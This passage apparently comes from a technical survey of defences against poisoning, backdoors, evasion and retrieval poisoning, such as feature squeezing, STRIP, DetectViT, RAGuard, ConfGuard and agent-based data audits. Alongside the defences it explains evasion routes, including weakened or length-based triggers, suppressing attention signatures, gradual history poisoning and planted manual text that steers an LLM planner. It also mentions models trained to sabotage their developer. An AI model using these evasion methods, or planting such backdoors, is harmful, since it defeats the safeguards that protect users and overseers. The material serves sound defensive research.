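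Verdicts on the same job also vary from one audit to the next. If each audit independently had a 56.2% chance of catching an attack, an attacker who submitted the same job three times would have an 82% chance of getting at least one copy through.

To reduce this variation, Egler and colleagues ran ten audits of each job and gave the results to an eleventh agent, which could read the full records and investigate further. With only samples and queries, this arrangement detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit took several minutes and cost about $1, so the full arrangement would cost at least $10 per job, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself.

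### Naming an attack from training logs

Shin, Jang and Choi (2025), in *PoisoningGuard*, built an agent that looks for poison in the record of a training run. It works as follows:

1. The agent runs the training program and logs the model's accuracy and any errors.
2. A language model summarises the logs and looks for signs of an attack, such as a sudden fall in accuracy.
3. It compares the pattern with descriptions of known attacks.
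4. It searches a database of security papers for passages that match the pattern.
5. It names the attack and the paper that introduced it, and explains its conclusion.

The user can then ask further questions, because the agent keeps its earlier findings in memory.

Shin and colleagues tested the agent on one attack, Brainwash, which makes models that learn a series of tasks forget the earlier ones. When the model learned the tenth task, its average accuracy on the first nine fell from 56.4% to 10.0%. The agent correctly named the attack, and its database included the paper that describes it.

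A fixed rule that raised an alarm after any drop of 20 percentage points would also have caught this 46-point fall, so the agent contributed only the name and the explanation. A backdoor would be much harder to find by looking for a large drop. The one that Gu and colleagues planted in their road-sign detector lowered average accuracy by less than a point.

The agent's faithfulness score of 0.73 measures how well evidence such as the logs and retrieved papers supported its statements, and its answer relevancy score of 0.77 measures how directly it answered the questions. Neither of these two published scores measures detection, and an agent could score well on both while explaining the wrong attack if it retrieved the wrong paper and summarised it accurately. Shin and colleagues report no results for clean training runs or for other attacks, so the agent's recall and false positive rate are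 unknown.

### Detection rules learned from mistakes

A guard can also improve its own rules as it works. A second paper titled *GuardAgent* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a guard, which is unrelated to the system that Xiang and colleagues built to supervise other agents. It protects recommendation systems in which a language model reads product information and decides what to suggest. Sellers write that information, and a dishonest one can alter the wording so that the system recommends a product more often.

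The agent screens the titles and descriptions of items when the recommendation system is in use. It does not screen training data. Its relevance to training data lies in how it learns:

1. A language model writes a few starting rules, for example that exaggerated claims are suspicious.
2. The agent receives pairs of texts, one genuine and one manipulated, and picks the one it thinks is manipulated.
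3. When it is wrong, it stores the pair together with its mistaken reasoning.
4. After three mistakes, it compares the stored pairs. It looks for signs of manipulation that it missed and for ordinary wording that misled it.
5. It revises the rules, preferably by narrowing existing ones instead of adding new ones.

To check a new title, the agent applies the current rules, consults the three most similar examples in its memory, and gives a verdict with reasons. Yang and colleagues tested it on musical instruments from Amazon and businesses from Yelp. In the table, the false negative rate is the share of manipulated texts that the detector missed.

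| Detector | Amazon, false positives | Amazon, false negatives | Yelp, false positives | Yelp, false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 3% | 12% | 1% | 32% |
| Language model with the starting rules, never revised | 8% | 25% | 0% | 52% |
| Language model with similar examples but no rules | 5% | 21% | 4% | 35% |
| Small language model fine-tuned as a classifier | 8% | 40% | 4% | 36% |
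| Filter for improbable text | 1% | 98% | 1% | 99% |

Revising the rules halved the misses on Amazon and reduced false alarms. On Yelp, it cut the misses from 52% to 32% but added one false alarm per 100 genuine texts. The agent had the most difficulty with attacks that replaced single words with similar ones, especially in business names, which vary more than product titles.

When the agent did not learn from several mistakes at once, recall fell from 88% to 67% on Amazon and from 68% to 49% on Yelp. The agent also needs someone to supply the correct answers, so it can learn only from manipulations that someone has already identified.

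Yang and colleagues also tested the agent on an attack it had not seen while learning, and it caught every case with almost no false alarms. But the example of this attack in their paper contains strings of exclamation marks and open commands to the recommendation system, which make it much easier to spot than a changed word.

Half of the texts in the main test were manipulated, far more than a shop would normally expect. If 100 of 10,000 Amazon listings were manipulated, the agent would catch 88 of them and wrongly flag 297 others, for a precision of 23%.

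An attacker can also poison a recommendation system's training data with fake users who rate or buy certain products. *SemanticShield* (2025) uses a language model to find these fake profiles. It reports near-perfect detection with very few false alarms, even for two attacks the model was not trained on. A profile may be easier to judge than a title because it contains many choices that have to make sense together.

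### Agents compared with fixed filters

The most direct comparison uses a different kind of data. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) tested four ways of finding attacks in the operating logs of an energy-forecasting system. The logs covered 18 periods with an attack and 180 without.

| Method | Attacks found, of 18 | False alarms, of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with worked examples and a requirement for evidence | 14 | 5 |
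| Language model that reads the log once | 13 | 16 |
| Fixed rules | 11 | 8 |
| Agent that plans its steps but has no examples | 9 | 12 |

The best agent found only one more attack than the single reading by a language model, but it raised less than a third as many false alarms. The agent without examples found fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than the fixed rules, so planning alone did not help. With only 18 attacks, the differences in detection are small.

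An agent's main advantage in auditing training data is that it can combine several kinds of evidence. In Egler and colleagues' tests, the agent used the data to decide what to try, and compared answers from the original and fine-tuned models to see whether fine-tuning had changed anything. A filter that scores samples one at a time cannot run this experiment.

A person can also check an agent's reasons. If an agent claims that a certain system prompt makes a model dangerous, an engineer can run the model with that prompt to test the claim. A sample's high spectral score alone gives the engineer much less to check. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models together. The pair identified all three models that the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic, the researchers' own company,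 and flagged neither of the harmless ones. This was a comparatively easy test because the team had not trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. Reasons are useful only if somebody reads them critically, as the audit of the subliminal learning attack shows.

The time each check takes limits how much data an agent can audit. *MEMSAD* (2026), a study of poisoned entries in the memories of AI agents, found that a language model took about 1.2 seconds to check an entry, while a fixed filter took less than a millisecond. At those speeds, checking a million samples one after another would take about 14 days with the language model and under 17 minutes with the filter. The study recommends running the filter first and sending only borderline entries to the language model. This saves time, but the language model never checks poisoned entries that the filter scores as clearly safe.

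Unlike a distance calculation, an agent is also vulnerable to what the attacker's text says. An attacker could include statements that the dataset is harmless, or fill it with material that distracts the agent from the poison. Egler and colleagues tried to distract their agent and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

The most serious difficulty is poison that looks harmless in every sample. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that none of 11 data-level defences reliably stopped its poison, even when a language-model judge was told exactly how the attack worked. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, lists detecting disguised poison among the most important open problems in data auditing, a field it calls "significantly underdeveloped".

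If a guard finds nothing in the data, it can still examine the trained model. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. They applied it to nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in a secret code, an attack that may leave no recognisable sign in the data. A language model condensed each model's answers into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. The descriptions mentioned the loss of refusals but never the code. All nine models had been attacked, so this test does not measure how often the method would wrongly flag a harmless model.

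An agent can also use the add-on as a tool. In Shenoy and colleagues' tests on the AuditBench models, an agent with the add-on identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The gain may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported 58.0% with the best of their own tools.

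## Testing a prediction by changing the input

A prediction guard can test each answer as the model produces it, even if checks of the training data and the trained model have revealed no attack. It runs the model on the input and on altered copies of it, then compares the answers. In its basic form, the guard needs neither the training data nor access to the model's internals, but it does need an assumption about how the answer to a clean input changes when the input is altered. Feature squeezing established this approach for evasion attacks, and STRIP established it for backdoors.

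### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain much more detail than a model needs to recognise them, and that this surplus gives an evasion attacker room to work. Their guard removes some of the detail and checks whether the prediction survives:

1. Run the model on the input and record the probability of each class.
2. Make several simplified copies of the input.
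3. Run the model on each copy.
4. Measure how far each copy's probabilities lie from the original ones.
5. Reject the input if the largest distance exceeds a threshold.

The guard can simplify an image by using fewer shades. To reduce a pixel value between 0 and 1 to $i$ bits, it multiplies the value by $2^i - 1$, rounds the result and divides by $2^i - 1$. With one bit, every pixel of a grey image becomes black or white, so an attacker's change to a dark pixel from 0.1 to 0.4 has no effect because both values round to 0. Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, which removes isolated altered pixels. Non-local smoothing averages similar patches from a wider area of the image.

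The distance is

$$d(x) = \max_k \; \| g(x) - g(s_k(x)) \|_1$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $s_k(x)$ is the copy made by the $k$-th simplification, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The result lies between 0 and 2.

Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a stop sign, and the road-sign classifier gives it probabilities of 0.05 for stop, 0.90 for speed limit and 0.05 for warning. After smoothing, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The distance is 0.70 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.40. For an unaltered photograph of a stop sign, the probabilities might move from 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03 to 0.88, 0.08 and 0.04, a distance of 0.08.

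Xu and colleagues tested up to eleven attacks on each of three datasets, with 100 images per attack. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images used for tuning exceeded it, then measured the results on other images.

| Dataset | Threshold | Successful attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
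| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

The thresholds differ so much because simplifying a digit barely changes the model's prediction, while simplifying some clean photographs shifts it by more than half the maximum distance. The guard has to let these photographs through. When false positives on CIFAR-10 were held to a stricter limit of 1.28%, the guard caught only 61.9% of successful attacks.

On CIFAR-10, the guard caught at least 98% of the images from each version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that alters the model's prediction. It caught only 20.8% of the images from the fast gradient sign method, an older attack that changes every pixel in a single step. Xu and colleagues suspect the older attack is harder to catch because it makes larger changes, which mildly simplifying the image does not undo.

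They also tested an attacker who knows about the guard and searches for an image that fools the model while keeping the distance below the threshold. On digits, the attack succeeded 68% of the time if the attacker could change the pixels without limit, though a person would often find the resulting images suspicious. With changes of at most 0.3 per pixel, it succeeded 1% of the time. Varying the rounding cut-off at random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for three cut-offs at once raised it to 46.5%. They did not repeat the test on photographs, where the much looser threshold should make evasion easier.

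Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, also use rounding that the attacker cannot predict. They turn each pixel value into a whole number and round it to the prime just below or just above, depending on a secret bit. For example, 38 becomes 37 or 41. They then compare the images nearest to the rounded image, found without running the model on it, with the images nearest to the unrounded image in the model's internal representation. An evasion attack moves the representation towards another class, but the rounded image should keep most of its old neighbours.

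The rounding itself removes little of the attack. On a scale of 10,000 steps, it can remove changes of up to about 0.0018 per pixel, but typical attacks change pixels by at least 0.0039. Kaul and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the gaps between primes and the variability of the representations, that the two sets of neighbours must still disagree.

### STRIP

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, started from the attacker's main advantage. A typical backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger, so it should also work if the rest of the image changes drastically. Their guard makes such changes deliberately:

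1. Draw $N$ images at random from a small set of clean ones.
2. Blend each of them with the input, so that every copy shows two pictures on top of each other.
3. Run the model on all the copies.
4. Compute how uncertain each prediction is, and take the average.
5. Flag the input if the average is too low.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $p_{jc}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for copy $j$, the entropy $h_j$ of that copy and the average entropy $H$ are

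$$h_j = \sum_{c} p_{jc} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{jc}}, \qquad H = \frac{h_1 + h_2 + \dots + h_N}{N}$$

Entropy is zero when the model assigns a probability of 1 to one class. With three classes, it reaches its maximum of 1.58 when all three are equally likely.

In an invented example, the guard receives two photographs of stop signs, one clean and one with a Post-it that makes a backdoored model answer "speed limit". The guard blends each with the same four clean photographs. The probabilities are for stop, speed limit and warning, in that order.

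| Blended with | Clean input | Entropy | Input with trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speed limit sign | 0.50, 0.50, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| A warning sign | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Another warning sign | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Another stop sign | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Average | | 1.14 | | 0.28 |

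A threshold of 0.5 would flag the input with the trigger and accept the clean one. A single copy would not be enough to tell them apart, because the clean input blended with another stop sign has an entropy of 0.57, and so does one of the copies with the trigger.

The formula measures how unsure the model is about each copy, not how much the answer varies between copies. Suppose the model labelled two copies of a clean input "stop", one "speed limit" and one "warning", each time giving its chosen label a probability of 0.98 and each other class 0.01. The answers would depend on the blending, but the average entropy would be only 0.16, so STRIP would raise a false alarm. Averaging the probabilities before computing the entropy would give 1.50. STRIP therefore works best on models that become unsure when they see a confusing picture.

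Gao and colleagues blended each input with 100 clean images. At a false positive rate of 1%, the guard missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a small square trigger and no triggered images on CIFAR-10 or a road-sign dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it missed 0.1% of images with a trigger at 10% opacity.

An attacker can try to hide the low entropy by adding blended images with the trigger to the training data and labelling them at random. Gao and colleagues found that this made clean and triggered inputs hard for the guard to distinguish, while the attack still succeeded 99.95% of the time. But it also raised the entropy of clean inputs above 3.0, close to the maximum of 3.32 for ten classes, compared with an average of 1.11 in an earlier test with the same trigger. A defender who tests the model on clean images before using it could notice that something is wrong.

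### Fragile attacks and stable ones

Feature squeezing flags an input when the prediction changes a lot, while STRIP flags it when the prediction changes too little, because the two methods detect different attacks. An evasion attack pushes one image just across the boundary between two classes, so a slight disturbance can push it back. A model with a backdoor has learned the trigger from many different images, so it gives the same prediction when the trigger is present, whatever else the image shows.

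| Input | After mild simplification | After strong blending |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Prediction stays | Prediction becomes uncertain |
| Evasion attack | Prediction often changes | Prediction becomes uncertain |
| Simple backdoor | Prediction stays | Prediction stays certain |

Feature squeezing and STRIP each miss the attack that the other is designed to detect. If a guard runs only feature squeezing, the model's probabilities for a photograph with a Post-it trigger might change from 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 to 0.02, 0.97 and 0.01. The distance of 0.02 is smaller than for many clean photographs, so the guard accepts the attacker's answer. If a guard runs only STRIP, blending destroys the evasion attacker's small alterations along with everything else, so the entropy looks normal.

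A guard cannot save time by running feature squeezing and STRIP on the same altered copies of an input. Feature squeezing relies on changes too mild to alter the prediction for a clean input, and STRIP relies on changes that do alter it.

This contrast has exceptions. An attacker can design a sticker that fools an untampered model from many angles and distances. If the sticker still works in a blended picture, as it might, STRIP could catch it and feature squeezing could miss it. Triggers can also be fragile. *TeCo*, a later backdoor guard, applies common corruptions such as blurring and looks for inconsistent results across them. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) explains that this approach needs only the predicted label, without probabilities or a separate set of clean images.

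### Triggers that blending destroys or sets off

STRIP fails if the trigger stops working in the blended copies. Gao and colleagues tested a backdoor that responded to its trigger only in images from seven of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and concluded that STRIP is ineffective against such backdoors. The backdoor needs both the trigger and evidence that the image belongs to one of the seven classes, and blending probably weakens that evidence. Abbasi and colleagues add that attackers can evade such tests by generating a separate trigger for each input.

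An attacker can also weaken the trigger. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes training that makes the trigger less robust, so that the model's answers vary when the guard disturbs the input. STRIP clearly separated inputs with ordinary triggers from clean inputs, but inputs with weakened triggers overlapped substantially with clean ones. The attack succeeds less often with a weakened trigger, which the attacker may accept if failed attempts do them little harm.

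Some triggers are fragile without special training. *When the World Lies* (2026) studied models that predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. A planner uses these predictions to control a machine. STRIP perfectly separated inputs with a patch trigger from clean ones, with an area under the ROC curve of 1.00. For a trigger that adds a pattern to the whole image, the area fell to 0.72, because blending weakened the pattern too much for it to affect the planner.

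Adapting STRIP to other kinds of data requires another way to disturb the input. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) extended the same entropy test beyond images. For speech, *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026; first presented in 2024) mixes other sounds into a recording. Xin and Lv found that adding the sounds at a fixed volume disturbs quiet recordings more than loud ones, so they scale the sounds to a set signal-to-noise ratio. Their system then tries to mask the trigger's frequencies and recognise the speech anyway, so that a false alarm does not block a legitimate user's command.

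For language models, a guard can add unrelated text to the input and measure the entropy of the first token in the answer. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that this text could itself set off a backdoor triggered by input length. The backdoor activated when the input reached 90 tokens, and each piece of added text was about 60 tokens long. Inputs of 25 to 34 tokens therefore ended up near 90 tokens, and their entropy was close to that of a clean model. Longer inputs reliably passed 90 tokens and gave low entropy, so STRIP caught the backdoor only when its own added text made the input long enough.

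The test transfers poorly to models that label every pixel of an image. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) computed an entropy for each pixel and found the test ineffective at distinguishing clean images from poisoned ones.

*Like Oil and Water* (2025) tested STRIP on models trained to work well for under-represented groups in the data. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. The paper suggests this happened because the strong constraints used in such training leave the model unsure about all kinds of input.

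Predictions for clean inputs can also be unusually certain. When Gao and colleagues used a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image as the trigger, the lowest entropy among clean images was 0.0035 and the highest among triggered ones was 0.0024. A threshold between the two values separated the images correctly in that test, but the margin was so small that a clean image with slightly lower entropy would have caused a false alarm.

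### The cost of repeated inference

Feature squeezing with three simplifications runs the model four times per input. STRIP needs one run for the input and one for each copy. Gao and colleagues found that ten copies were enough on the road-sign dataset. The check added 6.1 milliseconds to an ordinary prediction time of 4.6 milliseconds. The added time was far less than that of ten separate predictions because the graphics processor handled the copies together, but it still had to process ten extra images.

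The test takes longer when the model is larger or the input is harder to alter. In *When the World Lies*, the action-based version of STRIP was too slow for real-time control even with only eight altered copies of the input. The paper therefore proposes blending the model's internal representations instead of the images. On the patch trigger, this was just as accurate and took a fraction of the time. *STAR* (2026), which deals with backdoors in the reasoning of language models, also describes repeated queries as too slow and expensive for live services.

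*DetectViT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares several current guards on vision transformers, the networks that process images in most multimodal models. The table shows results for two attacks, BadViT and TrojViT, which use optimised patches as triggers.

| Guard | How it changes the input | BadViT: recall | BadViT: false positives | TrojViT: recall | TrojViT: false positives | Seconds per image |
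|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | Blurring and other corruptions | 78.0% | 61.9% | 55.0% | 51.8% | 2.5 to 4.3 |
| Scale-Up | Amplifies the image by several factors | 88.7% | 30.7% | 85.0% | 42.0% | 0.03 |
| PatchProc | Manipulates individual patches | 90.6% | 18.4% | 87.6% | 21.4% | 0.7 |
| BackdoorIDS | Masks more and more of the image | 80.8% | 9.7% | 5.0% | 10.8% | 0.2 |
| DetectViT | Does not change it | 100% | 1.6% | 90.8% | 5.9% | 0.01 |

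To keep up with a camera that records 30 frames a second, a guard must check each frame in about 33 milliseconds. TeCo takes 4.3 seconds per image, so it would fall 129 frames behind on a single check. All the guards that alter the input also wrongly flagged about 10% or more of clean images. BackdoorIDS almost completely missed TrojViT because it examines the model's representation of the image, and TrojViT plants its backdoor in the final classification layer.

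DetectViT runs the model once and examines its attention heads, the components that weight different parts of an image. On a clean image, different heads attend to different regions. A visible patch makes nearly all of them attend to the same place, and a faint trigger across the whole image makes attention much more concentrated in some heads than in others. DetectViT flags an image if either effect is unusually strong. Unlike STRIP, it needs access to the model's internals, but it can also check captioning models, which have no fixed list of classes.

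The low false positive rates depend partly on which clean images are used to set the threshold. Against the BadCLIP backdoor, DetectViT wrongly flagged 0.17% of clean images when the threshold was set using iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. With six other collections, the rate was between 2.7% and 8.5%.

An attacker can also train the backdoor to avoid both effects. Huang and colleagues conclude that this ruins the attack, and BadCLIP's success rate did fall to 14.9%. But when they suppressed only one effect in BadVision, an attack on image captioning, DetectViT detected nothing and the attack still succeeded 35% of the time. That rate might be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

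### Removing retrieved documents one at a time

Many language-model systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and anyone who can add a document to the collection can try to plant a false answer. Blending such documents makes little sense, but a guard can remove them. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, a study from July 2026, test this idea:

1. The system retrieves the five documents that best match the question.
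2. The language model answers with all five.
3. It answers five more times, each time without one of the documents.
4. The guard scores each document by how its removal changed the answer and the model's uncertainty.
5. It discards the document with the highest score.

The score for document $i$ is

$$A_i = (1 - s_i) + \lambda \max(0, \; H_{\text{all}} - H_{-i})$$

where $s_i$ is the similarity between the answers with and without the document, $H_{\text{all}}$ and $H_{-i}$ are the model's entropies in the two cases, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The second term counts only if the model becomes more certain without the document.

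Suppose a poisoned document leads a system to answer that a bridge opened in 1975, and the system answers 1932 when that document is removed. If the similarity of the two answers is 0.6 and the entropy falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the document scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Removing an accurate document would also change the answer if it were the only source for the correct year. If its removal made the model less certain, it would score only the 0.4 for the changed answer. The guard would flag the poisoned document if it compared the two, but if no document were poisoned, it could discard the accurate one.

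Kumar and colleagues also trained a second version of the search component to rank poisoned documents lower. They tested both versions on 1,000 factual questions. The attack success rates cover only questions for which the system retrieved a poisoned document.

| Poisoning rate | Search component | Questions exposed to poison | Success without guard | Success with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ordinary | 69 | 10.1% | 0% |
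| 10% | Trained against poison | 69 | 7.2% | 0% |
| 30% | Ordinary | 190 | 5.3% | 0% |
| 30% | Trained against poison | 190 | 6.8% | 0% |

Without the guard, the attacks succeeded between 2.9% and 10.1% of the time across the poisoning rates tested. The zero success rates with the guard are based on few cases. In the first row, 10.1% of 69 questions is seven successful attacks, and the other rows represent five, ten and thirteen. Even if the true success rate with the guard were 4%, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing no successes in 69 independent attempts. The attacks were also weak, because a language model had rewritten genuine documents to include errors without optimising them against the system. Each condition was run only once.

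In a separate experiment, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise poisoned documents from eight measurements, including the answer similarity and change in entropy that the guard uses. A classifier based on a weighted sum achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. The guard's score is also a simple sum. A more complex classifier reached 0.81. These results do not contradict the zeros, because the experiment used a smaller language model and because missing a poisoned document does no harm if the document never affects the answer. But they suggest that these measurements do not reliably identify poison in general.

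The guard makes six model calls for five documents and eleven for ten, compared with one call for an unchecked answer. It does not need another call after discarding a document, because it has already generated the answer without it. If the developer runs the model locally, it can generate the answers that each omit a document together, so the whole check takes about as long as two batches. Batching does not reduce the computation, and a developer who pays per call still pays for every call.

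Removing documents can also make retrieval worse, because the guard sometimes removes correct ones. At the 30% poisoning rate, the search component trained against poison retrieved the correct document for 31.8% of questions. After the guard removed the documents it suspected, the figure fell to 27.4%.

The guard can miss a wrong answer that looks similar to the right one, such as a date that is off by a year. It can also miss poisoned documents when several support the same false claim, because removing any one of them doesn't change the answer. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the procedure after each removal, but have not measured whether this works. If two documents hide each other's influence, the guard has no basis for removing either in the first round. Testing every pair would expose them, but would take ten more calls for five documents and 45 more for ten.

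## Checking a prediction against independent evidence

A guard can compare a model's answer with evidence that the attacker does not control. For example, it can check a road-sign classifier's output against a map. This comparison can catch some errors that rerunning the model on altered inputs would miss because they appear in every run, such as a false date that several poisoned documents support. It may miss them if the attacker can also alter the evidence.

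*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes such a guard for a system that plans jet engine maintenance. One model uses an engine's sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles the engine has left. A language model, the planner, uses this prediction and passages from maintenance manuals to choose between immediate maintenance, an inspection and no action. An attacker can alter the sensor readings or plant text in a manual. ConfGuard checks both the prediction and the planner's decision. It first estimates how wrong the prediction might be.

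### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction:

1. Set aside some examples with known true values that the model did not see in training.
2. Run the model on these $n$ examples and record the size of each error.
3. Choose $\alpha$, the share of cases in which the range may miss the true value.
4. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $q$.
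5. For a new prediction $f$, report the range from $f - q$ to $f + q$.

Suppose the model's errors on nine engines were 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12, 15, 20 and 28 cycles, and $\alpha$ is 10%. The position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so $q$ is the ninth error, 28. If the model predicts 70 cycles for a new engine, the range is 42 to 98.

The new engine's error, still unknown, is the tenth. If nothing distinguishes the new engine from the other nine, its error is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the range contains the true value at least 90% of the time, a percentage called the coverage. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) gives the formal condition, exchangeability, which requires that shuffling the examples, including the new one, leave their joint distribution unchanged.

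The guarantee holds for any model, although a poor model produces wide ranges. It applies only to the average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for one type of engine than for another. For a classifier, the same procedure produces a set of labels instead of a range.

### Why the guarantee fails under attack

An attacker who alters the new engine's sensor readings makes them different from those of the nine engines used for calibration. If the attack lowers the prediction from 70 cycles to 5, the range becomes −23 to 33. If the engine actually has 75 cycles left, the true value is far outside that range.

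Even random changes to an input can sharply reduce coverage, the share of label sets that contain the correct label. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested language models that sort network traffic into types of attack. The label sets were meant to have 95% coverage, but coverage fell to about 85%, 39% and 9% on three datasets after random changes to features that an attacker controls, such as packet counts.

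Calibrating on traffic with the same kind of random changes brought coverage back to about 95%. But on one dataset, the average prediction set contained 4.2 of the five possible labels, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from it. An attacker who queried the model and kept the most damaging of 20 changes pushed coverage on that dataset back down to between 76% and 88%.

Restricting the model to features that the attacker cannot reach worked better. In a test on another dataset, none of 180 attempts changed the model's input, so coverage stayed the same. The restriction lowered accuracy on ordinary traffic by 7 to 14 percentage points, from above 99%.

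*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) also calibrated on attacked examples, using images. Coverage stayed close to the target over a range of attack strengths, but the defender has to guess roughly how strong the attack will be. Planted text can similarly reduce coverage for language models. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), unanimous wrong answers from other models lowered coverage to between 61% and 74% in three of four models, against a target of 90%.

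ConfGuard uses the range as a fixed measure of uncertainty and checks other evidence for signs that the prediction is false. It does not rely on the range still having 90% coverage during an attack.

### What the physical limits add

The simplest physical limit is that remaining life cannot be negative. The model also caps its predictions at 125 cycles, so a guard could check that each prediction falls between 0 and 125. This check would miss the most dangerous attack. If an engine has 15 cycles left and an attacker raises the prediction to 65, the false value would pass because another engine could have 65 cycles left.

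ConfGuard therefore uses a limit that applies to each engine individually. As an engine runs, its remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use. The guard takes the predictions it has already accepted for that engine and carries them forward to the present:

$$A = \text{median}(f_1 - j_1, \; f_2 - j_2, \; \dots, \; f_k - j_k)$$

Here $f_i$ is an accepted prediction and $j_i$ is its age in cycles. Suppose the guard accepted predictions of 74 three cycles ago, 72 two cycles ago and 73 one cycle ago. Subtracting each prediction's age gives 71, 70 and 72, with a median of 71. A new prediction of 70 is consistent with this median, but an attacked prediction of 5 is 66 cycles below it, so the guard sends that case to a person. Predictions near the cap of 125 need an exception because a fairly new engine can stay at the cap for many cycles. The guard also escalates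 a case if the lower end of the conformal range falls too far below zero.

Clean predictions fluctuate too, so the guard needs a tolerance. Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to escalate at most 5% of a clean engine's cases on average. They could not calibrate on individual predictions as if these were exchangeable, because consecutive predictions share 29 of their 30 cycles of readings. The guard also leaves wrongly rejected predictions out of its history, which makes further false alarms more likely. When they did calibrate on individual predictions, with a history of five predictions, the guard escalated 14.0% of clean cases. Calibrating on whole engine histories lowered this to 3.4%, but requires at least 19 of them for a 5% target.

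The main test used 10,196 cases from 100 simulated engines. The attacker knew the guard's thresholds, had one attempt against a clean history, and could move a prediction by up to 65 cycles.

| Check | Clean cases sent to a person | Failing engines passed off as safe | Healthy engines sent for maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physical range | 0.4% | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Last 30 accepted predictions | 2.7% | 0% | 4.6% |

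The last two columns give the share of cases in which the attacker could succeed. The history check was less effective on harder data. On simulated engines with six operating conditions, the attacker could still pass off failing engines as safe in 9.9% of cases. On data from a real air-production unit in the Porto metro, with a shorter history, the figure was 18.3%.

A conventional detector of unusual sensor readings stopped a fixed attack completely, doing slightly better than the history check. But an attacker who knew the detector's threshold could trigger unnecessary maintenance in 50.4% of healthy cases, compared with 4.6% for the history check. Small changes to the readings can move the prediction a long way without looking unusual enough for the conventional detector to flag, whereas the history check limits how far the prediction can move.

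A guard that checks each prediction against a history of earlier ones is vulnerable because that history comes from the model under attack. An attacker who can alter every reading can lower the prediction in small steps. The guard accepts each step and adds it to the history, so the reference value moves with the attack. In a simulation of an idealised attacker of this kind, 63.8% of healthy cases ended in a false maintenance order. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48.0%, but updating it every 50 cycles gave 65.5%, because the reference was then too old to track the engine. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest comparing predictions with the last state that a person verified, which the attacker cannot rewrite.

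### Checking the planner's decision

A text attack can succeed without a false prediction. In one of ConfGuard's examples, the range for an engine's predicted life is 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, and a planted passage in a manual calls for immediate replacement. The planner orders immediate maintenance and accurately reports a predicted life of 70 cycles. A guard that checked only whether 70 lies in the range would approve the order.

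ConfGuard instead determines which decision the range supports. The engine needs maintenance now if the upper end is below 25 cycles, and no action if the lower end is above 60. Any other range calls for an inspection. That is the case in this example, so the guard rejects the order. The planner gets one more attempt with fewer permitted actions, and after a second rejection the case goes to a person. Planted text cannot change the range, because the model that predicts remaining life does not take the manuals as input.

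Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checks with Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, as the planner. The table shows attack success rates over 300 queries per condition.

| Checks in use | Planted text | Altered sensor readings | Both attacks | Clean cases sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the prompt states the decision rule | 29% | 54% | 67% | Not possible |
| Decision only | 0% | 88% | 88% | 0% |
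| History only | 26% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| Decision and history | 0% | 12% | 12% | 8% |

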